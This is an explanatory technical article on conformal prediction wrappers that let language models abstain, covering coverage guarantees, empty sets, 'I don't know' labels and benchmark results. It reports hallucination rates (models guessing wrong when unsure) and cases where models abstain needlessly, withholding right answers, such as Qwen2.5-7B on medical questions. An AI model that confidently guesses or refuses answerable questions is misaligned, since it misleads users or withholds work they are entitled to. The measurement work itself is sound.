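# Conformal prediction with an abstain option for language model question answering

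## Prediction sets for language model answers

Language models answer many questions incorrectly, and their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for keeping the risk of error within stated limits. It uses a conformal wrapper, a procedure that takes a fixed model and returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The wrapper uses held-out questions with known answers to determine how inclusive the sets must be. It guarantees that, over many questions, the sets contain a right answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. Some questions are beyond the model's ability, so the wrapper also needs a way to abstain. Researchers have devised several methods, which look much the same to a user who sees "I don't know" but provide different guarantees.

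Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of the companies that make them, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions with open answers (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models came out in November, and the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

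The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions), which together imply roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude therefore gave more right answers than Gemini, but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

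### Split conformal prediction

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) credit Vovk and colleagues with the first book on conformal prediction, in 2005, and Papadopoulos and colleagues with split conformal prediction, now the most widely used variant, in 2002. The split form only requires querying the model, while the original form, full conformal prediction, requires refitting it for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large language model.

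The procedure requires a nonconformity score, s(x, y), which measures how badly candidate answer y fits question x according to the model. A higher score means a worse fit.

1. Collect n calibration questions, that is, questions with known answers that played no part in training the model, and compute the score of the right answer to each.
2. Choose an error level α. Here α limits the share of questions whose set contains no right answer.
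3. Compute k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest of the n scores as the threshold q̂.
4. For a new question, score every candidate answer and keep those with a score at or below q̂. The candidates that remain are the prediction set.

Calibration sets the threshold using only the model's scores for correct answers. The procedure can therefore guarantee how often the prediction set contains a correct answer, but it does not limit how many wrong answers the set also contains.

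If α is too small relative to n, k exceeds n and there is no k-th smallest score, so the threshold is infinite and every candidate enters the prediction set. To avoid this, a wrapper needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration questions, which is nine for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01.

### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains a right answer. The proof that it is at least 1−α is short, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give it in essentially this form. Let s* be the score of the right answer to the new question. That answer is in the set exactly when s* ≤ q̂. Now line up all n+1 scores, the n calibration scores and s*, from smallest to largest, and suppose that no two are equal. If the new question is the same sort of question as the others, s* is equally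 likely to land in any of the n+1 places. It lies at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the first k places, and the chance of that is k/(n+1). Since k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up,

1−α ≤ k/(n+1) < 1−α + 1/(n+1).

Coverage is therefore at least 1−α, and if the scores are distinct, it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). The formula for k uses n+1 because the new score is ranked along with the other n. The lower bound still holds when scores tie, because a score equal to the threshold is included. The upper bound can fail, but adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores restores it.

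This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, but it requires exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test questions would not change their joint probability. Questions drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. So are questions from a finite bank that is shuffled and then split into calibration and test sets, even though those draws are not independent. Exchangeability fails when the calibration questions are about school biology and the test questions are about tax law.

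The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions and calibration samples, not for each question or topic. To adapt an example that Angelopoulos and Bates give for two groups of people, suppose that 90% of questions concern well-known facts and 10% concern obscure ones. Sets that always contain the right answer for the well-known facts and never for the obscure ones still have the promised 90% coverage. This matters for abstention because the obscure questions may be the ones the model should have declined to answer. Coverage of 1−α for each individual question would be far more useful, but no method can guarantee it in general.

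The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration samples. A deployed wrapper has one threshold, set from one batch of calibration questions, so its long-run coverage will be somewhat above or below the target, depending on the batch. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, when scores are distinct, this coverage follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, so coverage can easily be as low as 85%. With 1,000 calibration questions, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that number of questions for most purposes.

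### Two scores and a worked example

The guarantee holds for any score, but whether the sets are useful depends on the score. If the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of answers, just large enough to reach 90% coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure.

Two scores are usual when the model gives each option a probability p(y|x). The simpler is one minus that probability:

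s(x, y) = 1 − p(y|x).

*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls this score LAC, after the "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers" of Sadinle and colleagues. The other score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), is the sum of the probability of y and the probabilities of all options ranked above it.

Take a wrapper with 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1. Then k = ⌈0.9 × 100⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Say that with LAC it comes to 0.80. An option enters the set when 1 − p ≤ 0.80, in other words when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. Now suppose the model meets two new multiple-choice questions, on the capital of Australia and on the year the Suez Canal opened, and gives the options these probabilities:

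| Question | Option | Probability | LAC score | In the set at 0.80? | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes | 0.70 |
| | Sydney | 0.15 | 0.85 | no | 0.85 |
| | Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.90 | no | 0.95 |
| | Perth | 0.05 | 0.95 | no | 1.00 |
| Opening of the Suez Canal | 1859 | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes | 0.40 |
| | 1869 | 0.35 | 0.65 | yes | 0.75 |
| | 1875 | 0.15 | 0.85 | no | 0.90 |
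| | 1882 | 0.10 | 0.90 | no | 1.00 |

The LAC sets are {Canberra} and {1859, 1869}. In the Suez case, the model's top choice is wrong, since 1859 is when digging began, but the set also contains the right year, 1869. The user still has to work out which of the two years is correct.

The 90% guarantee applies across all questions, easy and hard together. Sets with a single answer might be right more or less often than that, so the set {Canberra} does not imply a 90% chance that Canberra is right.

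Confident mistakes on the calibration questions can enlarge the prediction sets. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, which is also the tenth largest. If the model had given the right option a probability of 0.05 or less on ten of the calibration questions, the threshold would be at least 0.95, and both questions' prediction sets would contain all four options. Coverage would still be 90%, but the sets would not help the user choose an answer.

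The wrapper computes a separate threshold for APS from the APS scores of the same 99 right answers. If that threshold were 0.92, the sets would be {Canberra, Sydney} and {1859, 1869, 1875}. APS usually gives larger sets than LAC, which gives the smallest sets on average. But Angelopoulos and Bates warn that LAC tends to cover hard groups of questions too rarely and easy groups too often, and APS is meant to reduce that imbalance. Their version of APS also includes the option at which the running total reaches or passes the threshold, so every set has at least one member. In this example, it would add Melbourne and 1882.

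### Multiple choice and open-ended questions

For multiple-choice questions, the wrapper can list every candidate answer. It reads the model's raw score for each option letter, as Kumar and colleagues did with LLaMA-13B, and rescales the four scores so they add up to one. The remaining steps are the same as above.

An open-ended question has no fixed list of options. The possible answers are all the strings the model could write, which are too many to score one by one. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues also point out in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* that a model generates each word based on the words before it, so the words of an answer are not exchangeable. Most researchers avoid both problems by treating a whole answer as one unit. They sample several answers from the model and handle them much like the options of a multiple-choice question. Exchangeability then has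 to hold only between questions, which is far more plausible.

A correct answer can be worded in several ways. Asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, a model may answer "George Eliot", "Mary Ann Evans" or "It was George Eliot", but the answer key contains only one of these. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, follow Quach and colleagues in using an admissibility function, a rule that returns 1 for an answer it accepts as right, whatever the wording, and 0 for any other. Accepted answers are called admissible. For computer code, the rule can be a set of tests that the program must pass. For factual questions, it might be a string comparison or a second model acting as judge.

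The guarantee is now that, with probability at least 1−α, the set contains at least one admissible answer. The ranking proof still works with one change. For each calibration question, the wrapper records the lowest score among the admissible answers in the sample, because the set contains an admissible answer exactly when that score is at or below the threshold. This approach has two weaknesses. If the checking rule accepts wrong answers, a set can satisfy the guarantee without containing a correct answer. The sample may also contain no admissible answer, in which case there is no finite score to record.

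### When the interface hides probabilities

Both LAC and APS need probabilities, but many commercial interfaces return only text. The usual substitute is to ask the same question many times and use each answer's share of the responses as its estimated probability. If 14 of 20 responses are "Canberra", its estimated probability is 0.70 and its LAC score is 0.30, as in the table. With open-ended questions, the wrapper first has to group answers that mean the same thing, or "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" would count as different answers.

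Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested how much is lost by using answer counts in place of the model's own probabilities. They drew 20 answers per question from six open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, on four sets of exam questions. They then computed the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they scatter, once from the counts and once from the probabilities. They scored each version by the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the average was 0.673 from counts and 0.661 from probabilities. On the medical questions of MedQA, it was 0.598 and 0.599. Counts therefore worked about as well as probabilities, at least with small models like these. But neither version separates right from wrong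 answers very well, and with a weak signal a wrapper can keep its coverage only by returning larger sets.

Counts are also coarse. Twenty samples allow only 21 different frequencies, so ties are common and coverage may exceed the upper bound. Counts are noisy as well. At a threshold of 0.80, an option needs four votes out of 20, but an option whose true probability is exactly 0.20 gets fewer than four about 41% of the time. The lower bound still holds if the wrapper samples calibration questions and new questions in the same way, with the same number of draws and the same settings, because the noise then affects both alike. Each question requires 20 calls to the model.

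### Forms of abstention

Abstention is any output by which the wrapper commits to no answer. The wrapper may return an empty set because no candidate scored at or below the threshold. It may put an abstain label, such as "I don't know", in the set. When sampling has not found a right answer often enough, it may return the entire space of possible answers, which is formally correct but useless to the reader. It may instead add a single label for all unsampled answers, to account for the missing mass, the probability that the answer lies outside the sample. It may withhold a single answer when the model's confidence is too low, to limit the joint error, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. It may withhold answers to limit the selective error, the share of the answers it gives that are wrong. It may also refuse a question before looking at any answers, because the question is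 too unlike the ones used for calibration.

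## Counting an abstention as a hit, a miss or neither

Coverage depends only on whether the prediction set contains a right answer, so the form of an abstention determines how it counts. Suppose a model cannot reliably date a minor medieval battle. If the wrapper returns an empty set, the question is a miss. If it returns the set of all possible dates, as Shahrokhi and colleagues do when the sampling budget is too small, the question is a hit. The user learns nothing about the battle in either case. A wrapper can also withhold its answer and leave the question out of the count. Ordinary coverage is an average over all questions, so it then no longer describes what the user sees, and the guarantee has to be about the answered questions only.

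### What overall coverage implies for answered questions

Let a be the abstention rate and c the coverage among answered questions, that is, the share of them whose set contains a right answer. Overall coverage is a weighted average of the result on the abstentions and the result on the answered questions. If every abstention is a hit, the guarantee becomes

a + (1−a)c ≥ 1−α, so c ≥ (1−α−a)/(1−a).

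If every abstention is a miss, the abstentions contribute nothing to coverage:

(1−a)c ≥ 1−α, so c ≥ (1−α)/(1−a).

Since c cannot exceed 1, the second inequality also means that a cannot exceed α. A wrapper with α = 0.1 can return empty sets on at most 10% of questions. This limit does not apply to sets that contain every possible answer.

For α = 0.1, coverage among answered questions is at least:

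| Abstention rate | Abstentions are hits | Abstentions are misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 85.7% | impossible |
| 50% | 80% | impossible |
| 90% | 0% | impossible |

The last row describes a wrapper that has 90% coverage but is useless, because it returns every possible answer to 90% of questions and only wrong answers to the rest.

An ordinary wrapper's guarantee applies to all its sets together, so it may not hold for the ones that remain after some are withheld. Suppose the wrapper may miss on up to 10% of all questions and shows a set only when it has one member, which happens for 70% of questions. All of the misses could be among the sets it shows, so the error rate for those sets could be as high as 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%. This is the same limit as if the withheld sets had counted as hits. To keep that rate to 10%, the wrapper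 has to calibrate its threshold specifically for the questions it answers.

These figures are worst cases, and the misses may be spread more evenly. Kumar and colleagues checked coverage separately for each set size when they tested LLaMA-13B on 16 exam subjects. With α = 0.1, sets with a single option contained the right answer close to 90% of the time in most subjects, although the guarantee does not ensure this.

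A wrapper may also have been calibrated on an unlucky sample. If its long-run coverage is 85% and it abstains on 30% of questions, with abstentions counted as hits, coverage among the answered questions could be as low as 78.6%.

### When LAC returns an empty set

With K options, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/K, so its LAC score (one minus that probability) is at most 1 − 1/K. A set can therefore be empty only if the threshold is below 1 − 1/K, which is 0.75 for four options and 0.5 for two. No set could be empty at the threshold of 0.80 in the earlier example.

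The threshold is lower when the model gives high probabilities to the right answers on most calibration questions. With a threshold of 0.35, an option needs a probability of at least 0.65 to be included in the set. The question about the capital of Australia still gets the set {Canberra}, because Canberra has a probability of 0.70. The Suez Canal question gets an empty set, because its top option, the wrong year 1859, has only 0.40. If the model is asked for the longest river in France and gives the Loire 0.60, the Rhône 0.25, the Seine 0.10 and the Garonne 0.05, the set is also empty, even though the Loire is right and well ahead of the others.

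An accurate model makes some empty sets unavoidable. Let e be the share of sets that are empty. The top answer has the lowest score, so every non-empty set contains it. Whenever the top answer is right and the set is not empty, the question is a hit. Coverage is therefore at least the model's accuracy minus e. If the scores are distinct, coverage is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). Putting the two together gives

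e ≥ α − 1/(n+1) − (1 − accuracy).

For a model with 97% accuracy, 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, this is 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.03 = 0.06. The wrapper returns an empty set for at least 6% of questions. At 92% accuracy the minimum is 1%, and at 99% accuracy it is 8%. At a fixed α, then, a more accurate model can abstain more often. (With these values of n and α, the formula for k involves no rounding, so coverage is exactly 90% and each minimum is one percentage point higher.)

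Calibration sets the threshold so that about 10% of right answers score above it and are missed. A model that is wrong on only 3% of questions makes too few mistakes to account for all of those misses. The rest come from questions where the top answer was right but the wrapper discarded it.

Suppose that the threshold for the 97% accurate model is below 0.5. An option then needs a probability above one half, so no set has more than one member. Suppose also that eight sets in every hundred are empty. The results for 100 typical questions are:

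| | Top answer right | Top answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper returns the top answer | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Wrapper returns an empty set | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

Among the answered questions, the error rate falls from 3% to 2.2%. To avoid one wrong answer, the wrapper has withheld seven right ones.

If the user sets α to 0.03 instead, the formula no longer requires any empty sets, though up to 3% of sets may still be empty. The empty sets at α = 0.1 occurred mostly because the user asked for less coverage than the model's accuracy already provided.

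*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), the paper by Sadinle and colleagues that gave LAC its name, already describes this effect. It considers classifiers that limit the error for each class while keeping the average set as small as possible. Because an empty set is the smallest possible set, such a classifier may return one wherever the error limits allow. The paper lists large permitted error levels, well-separated classes, and cases that fit none of the classes as circumstances that produce empty sets. Only the last has to do with the individual case being unusual.

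The minimum share of empty sets can be lower when many scores tie, which happens when a wrapper estimates probabilities from a few sampled answers.

### Classification with a reject option

Statisticians studied classifiers that may decline to answer long before conformal prediction existed. They call this classification with a reject option, and much of the work goes back to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a cutoff. LAC with a threshold below 0.5 follows the same rule, using calibration only to set the cutoff. It returns the top answer if that answer's probability is at least one minus the threshold, and nothing otherwise.

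*Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (2015) criticises conformal prediction because it "does not take into account the reject option in the risk". The error level α limits the proportion of misses among all cases, but a user who sees only the accepted answers wants to know what proportion of those are wrong.

With two classes, it is possible to work this out. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, accept a prediction only when the set has exactly one label. An empty set is always a miss and a set with both labels is always a hit, so any remaining misses must be among the single labels. If conformal prediction has an overall error rate of exactly α, the error rate of the accepted predictions is

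(α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

If α = 0.1 and 4% of sets are empty, 66% have one label and 30% have both, the accepted predictions have an error rate of (0.1 − 0.04)/0.66, or 9.1%. With no empty sets and 70% single-label sets, the rate would be 14.3%. A user can estimate this rate without knowing the correct answers by counting the empty and single-label sets in a large batch of new cases. The estimate becomes noisy when α is large because few sets then have a single label.

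The formula is exact for full conformal prediction with random tie-breaking when each right answer becomes known before the next case arrives. If a wrapper is calibrated only once, its long-run error rate depends on the calibration sample. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that two earlier papers, from 2016 and 2019, used the formula with one-time calibration without adjusting for this dependence, which is approximately right only for large calibration sets.

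They also plotted the error rate against the share of rejected cases on three datasets. A small α produces many two-label sets and a large α produces many empty ones, which limits how many predictions the classifier can accept. On a chemical dataset, with a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, at most about 40% of sets had a single label at any α, so the classifier had to reject at least about 60% of cases. When two values of α gave the same rejection rate but different error rates, the smaller α was the better choice. On a spam dataset, a stronger classifier reached very low error rates, but only by rejecting a large share of cases.

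For questions with more than two options, the formula gives an upper limit instead of an exact rate. A set with two of four options may leave out the correct answer, so some misses can fall outside the single-answer sets.

### Does an empty set mark an unusual question?

Many researchers treat an empty set as a sign that the input is unlike the model's training data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system for yes-or-no decisions that refers a case to a human expert when the prediction set is empty or contains both labels. It interprets an empty set as a sign of "atypical or out-of-distribution feature patterns". Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues similarly call an empty set a novelty rejection, because no label fits well, and a two-label set an ambiguity rejection, because the classifier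 cannot tell the labels apart.

Whether an empty set indicates novelty depends on the nonconformity score. In their nearest-neighbour experiment, the score of a label was the distance from the new case to the closest known example with that label. A case far from all known examples has a high score for both labels, so its set is empty, and "novelty" is a good name for it. In LAC, the probabilities of the options must add up to one, so they cannot all be low in the way that all distances can be large. An empty LAC set means that no option is far enough ahead of the others, which is closer to ambiguity. A model may also give 95% to one option of a nonsensical question, and the wrapper will then return that option as a confident answer.

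In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers to use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to judge whether a statement is true. They used 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program generated the made-up names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers removed any that matched a real place, medicine or word, so no model could have learned whether these statements were true.

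One of their classifiers, the mean-difference probe, trained only on true and false statements. It compares the average activations for the two groups and scores a new statement by its position along the line between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated it with α = 0.1, again on true and false statements only, and treated any set without exactly one label as a refusal. If empty sets marked unusual inputs, the probe should have refused nearly all of the invented statements. The refusal rates for four of the models on the city statements were:

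| Language model | True statements | False statements | Invented statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 10% | 7% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9% | 7% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With the first two models, the probe abstained on invented statements more often than on real ones, so an abstention gave some information about whether a statement was invented. With the other two, it gave almost none. With all four models, the probe labelled most of the invented statements true or false. The probe returns an empty set when a statement falls in the gap between the true and false groups, but a statement about an imaginary city can fall anywhere on the line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the probe relies on features that only correlate with truth in its training data.

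They also trained a classifier on all three kinds of statement, with "neither" as a third label. It assigned that label to at least 98% of the invented city statements and abstained on no more than 2% of them. But it abstained on 9% to 19% of the ordinary true and false statements, depending on the language model. This shows that most of a very accurate classifier's abstentions can be on ordinary cases. It does not test how the classifier handles unfamiliar input, since the classifier had trained on other invented statements.

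The minimum share of empty sets explains why. Without abstention, the classifier's labels for the city statements had an average correlation of 0.96 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. It made too few mistakes to account for the 10% of misses that α = 0.1 leads to, so abstentions had to make up the rest. With Llama-3-8B, for instance, it abstained on 12% of true statements, 14% of false ones and none of the invented ones, or about 10% of all statements. Wrong labels made up less than 1%.

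An empty set is weak evidence that a question is unusual, especially when the model is accurate and α is larger than its error rate. To detect unusual questions, a wrapper needs a score that compares the question itself with the calibration questions.

### Always including the top answer

The usual way to avoid returning an empty set is to add the model's top answer to it. Adding an answer can turn a miss into a hit but never the reverse, so coverage is still at least 1−α.

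The drawback is that the wrapper can no longer abstain in this way, and coverage may be well above the level the user chose. For the 97% accurate model with a threshold below 0.5, every set now contains only the top answer. Coverage is therefore 97%, the same as the model's accuracy, and the output is the same as it would be without the wrapper. Out of 100 questions, the user gets 97 right answers and three wrong ones, instead of 90 right answers, two wrong ones and eight blanks.

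If a blank does no harm, the blanks in this example are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. A compromise is to show the top answer with a warning that its score was above the threshold. The user then keeps the seven right answers and knows which eight to check. Users can easily misread the warning, though, because seven of those eight answers are correct.

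## "I don't know" as a label in the prediction set

A wrapper can also abstain by putting the words "I don't know" in the prediction set, either alone or beside ordinary answers. Before calibrating such a wrapper, its designer has to decide when this abstain label counts as a right answer. Some researchers add "I don't know" to every multiple-choice question as an extra option that is never correct. Others count it as the correct answer whenever the model is unable to answer. The user sees the same words either way, but the rules for a hit differ:

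| Prediction set | If the label is never correct | If the label is correct when the model cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer and "I don't know" | Hit | Hit |
| Only wrong answers and "I don't know" | Miss | Hit if the model cannot answer, otherwise a miss |
| Only "I don't know" | Miss | Hit if the model cannot answer, otherwise a miss |

If "I don't know" never counts as correct, a set containing only that label is a miss, just as an empty set is, so with α = 0.1 the wrapper can abstain this way on at most 10% of questions. If the label instead counts as correct whenever the model cannot answer, a model that fails on 40% of questions can return only "I don't know" for all of them without a miss.

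### How an option that is never correct enlarges the sets

A model's probabilities for the options add up to one, so an extra option takes probability from the others. In the earlier example with 99 calibration questions, the LAC threshold was 0.80, and an option needed a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. Suppose that the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.20 on every question and reduces the probabilities of the other options by a fifth. The right answers to the calibration questions then have higher scores, so the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and an option needs a probability of only 0.16 to enter the set.

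Canberra falls from 0.70 to 0.56 and Sydney from 0.15 to 0.12, so the set for the capital of Australia becomes {Canberra, "I don't know"}. The set for the Suez Canal becomes {1859, 1869, "I don't know"}. Each set has the same ordinary answers as before, plus the label, and the model still ranks those answers in the same order.

A model is likely to give the label more probability on hard questions. Suppose the label gets half of the probability when the right answer had less than 0.40 without it, and none otherwise. The threshold depends on the calibration questions where the right answer had a low probability, so it rises to 0.90, and an option now needs a probability of only 0.10 to enter the set. The label gets no probability on the Australian question, but the set for that question still grows to {Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne}. This easy question gets two extra wrong cities because the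 model gave probability to "I don't know" on hard ones.

With APS, the "I don't know" label adds its probability to the right answer's score if it ranks above that answer, and lowers the score if it ranks below. The right answers that determine the APS threshold usually rank low, so the threshold tends to rise here as well.

The wrapper still covers the original right answers at least 90% of the time if the calibration questions also had the extra option. The probabilities with the option define another nonconformity score, and the guarantee holds for any score. The guarantee fails if the designer adds the option only after calibration. In the example where the label always takes 0.20, the threshold would stay at 0.80, and an answer would need an original probability of at least 0.25 to enter the prediction set. If five of the 99 right answers had original probabilities between 0.20 and 0.25,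 coverage would drop by about five percentage points, to 85%.

Since "I don't know" is never the correct label, the wrapper can also delete it from the finished sets without losing coverage. A set that contained only this label then becomes empty.

### How often models chose the extra options

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question in a large benchmark to make the questions harder. Neither was ever the correct answer. They measured uncertainty by the size of the prediction sets. The benchmark had five tasks of 10,000 questions each, ranging from exam questions to choosing the best summary of a news article. Questions in three of the tasks already had four options. Questions in the dialogue and summary tasks had only two, so the researchers added two more, taken at random from other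 questions. The models therefore always chose among six options. The researchers used half of the questions for calibration, with α = 0.1, and averaged the set sizes over LAC and APS and over three prompt wordings.

The models are open ones from 2023 and early 2024, far weaker than current ones. Averages over the five tasks for six of them were:

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose "None of the above" | Set size with both options | Set size without them |
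|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 0.84% | 0.12% | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.54% | 1.07% | 2.06 | 1.69 |
| Yi-6B | 2.52% | 0.05% | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 0.00% | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.45% | 0.03% | 3.09 | 3.18 |
| MPT-7B | 0.02% | 0.00% | 3.57 | 3.74 |

The models rarely chose either extra option. The highest rate of "I don't know" on any task was 5.9%, from Yi-6B on the exam questions. Yet 12 of the 17 models had larger sets with the extra options than without them. An option can enter a set without being the most probable one, so a label that a model almost never chooses can still appear in many of its sets. The average set sizes do not show whether sets gained "I don't know" or another wrong answer.

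The five models whose sets became slightly smaller all answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model that guesses at random among four options needs an average of 3.6 options in its set to reach 90% coverage, and MPT-7B's sets were close to that size in both conditions.

Coverage of the original answers stayed close to or above the 90% target, as expected when calibration and test questions have the same options. With LAC, average coverage over the five tasks was between 89.9% and 90.7% for the eleven models of 6 to 14 billion parameters. With APS, it was between 90.1% and 95.2%. Part of the excess over 90% may come from a rule that replaced every empty set with the model's top option.

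*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same two scores and the same measure of set size to systems that look up documents before answering. Every question in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues had a right answer among its ordinary options, so "I don't know" was always marked wrong. Testing whether models abstain when they should requires questions on which abstaining is reasonable.

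### Medical questions with a missing detail

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) creates such questions by removing information from medical exams. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question comes in four versions: the original, the original with an added option to abstain, a version with a key detail removed, and a version with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini removed the detail by listing the key facts in the question, picking the one that mattered most for reaching the known answer, and rewriting the question without it.

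The researchers set α to 0.1 and used 30% of the questions for calibration and 70% for testing. They tried prompts with and without worked examples, and with and without a request to reason step by step. On MedQA, which has five original options, the average LAC set sizes with the plainest prompt were:

| Model | Original | Abstain option added | Detail removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
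| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an option to abstain increases a model's uncertainty far more than a missing detail does. The option enlarged the prediction sets more than the missing detail did for 15 of the 21 models tested in this condition, but the missing detail had the larger effect for the four most accurate models.

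Set size also overstates the effect of adding "I don't know", because that option can itself be in the set. When GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini had to reason step by step, their sets on the original MedQA questions contained all five options without "I don't know" and all six with it. That increase doesn't show whether the models had become less certain. A fairer comparison would count only the original options in each set.

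### What counts as correct when a detail is missing

A question without its key detail may no longer have an answer that a careful doctor would give. MedAbstain still keeps the original exam answer as the correct one, so a model that abstains is marked wrong. One appendix describes replacing a quarter of the correct answers with the abstain option, but this seems to apply only to the worked examples in some prompts. GPT-4.1's results support that reading. It scored 69% on the MedQA questions with a missing detail when it had no abstain option, and it never abstained when given one. If abstaining had been the correct answer to a quarter of these questions, adding the option should have lowered its score to about 52%, but the score fell only to 65%.

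The coverage guarantee therefore means that at least 90% of sets contain the original exam answer, even if the remaining text no longer justifies it. A set with only the abstain option counts as a miss, even when a doctor would have asked for more tests. A wrapper that sensibly abstained on all of these questions would have zero coverage. Machcha and colleagues report set sizes and accuracy but no measured coverage. With about 300 calibration questions, the long-run coverage of a single wrapper would typically fall between 87% and 93%.

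### Whether the models abstained on the right questions

The abstention rate in MedAbstain is the share of questions on which the model's top choice is the abstain option. On MedQA with the plainest prompt, it rose only modestly when a detail was missing:

| Model | Complete questions | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13% | 21% |
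| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 49% |

The differences between models are much larger than the effect of the missing detail. The abstention rate also depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 38% of complete questions with the plain prompt, 60% when asked to reason step by step, and 12% when the plain prompt included four worked examples.

Without the "I don't know" option, Qwen2.5-7B answered 54 of 100 complete questions correctly and 46 incorrectly. With the option, it answered 38 correctly and 24 incorrectly and abstained on the other 38, so it gave 22 fewer wrong answers but also 16 fewer right ones. Qwen2.5-14B lost about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided, which is hardly better than abstaining at random.

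Human annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a missing detail. The Qwen models under test abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. Five of the seven abstentions (71%) were therefore appropriate, which Machcha and colleagues describe as rarely abstaining without need. But abstaining was appropriate for 78% of the questions overall, so seven abstentions at random would have done about as well. With so small a sample, we can conclude only that the models missed most of the cases where they should have abstained.

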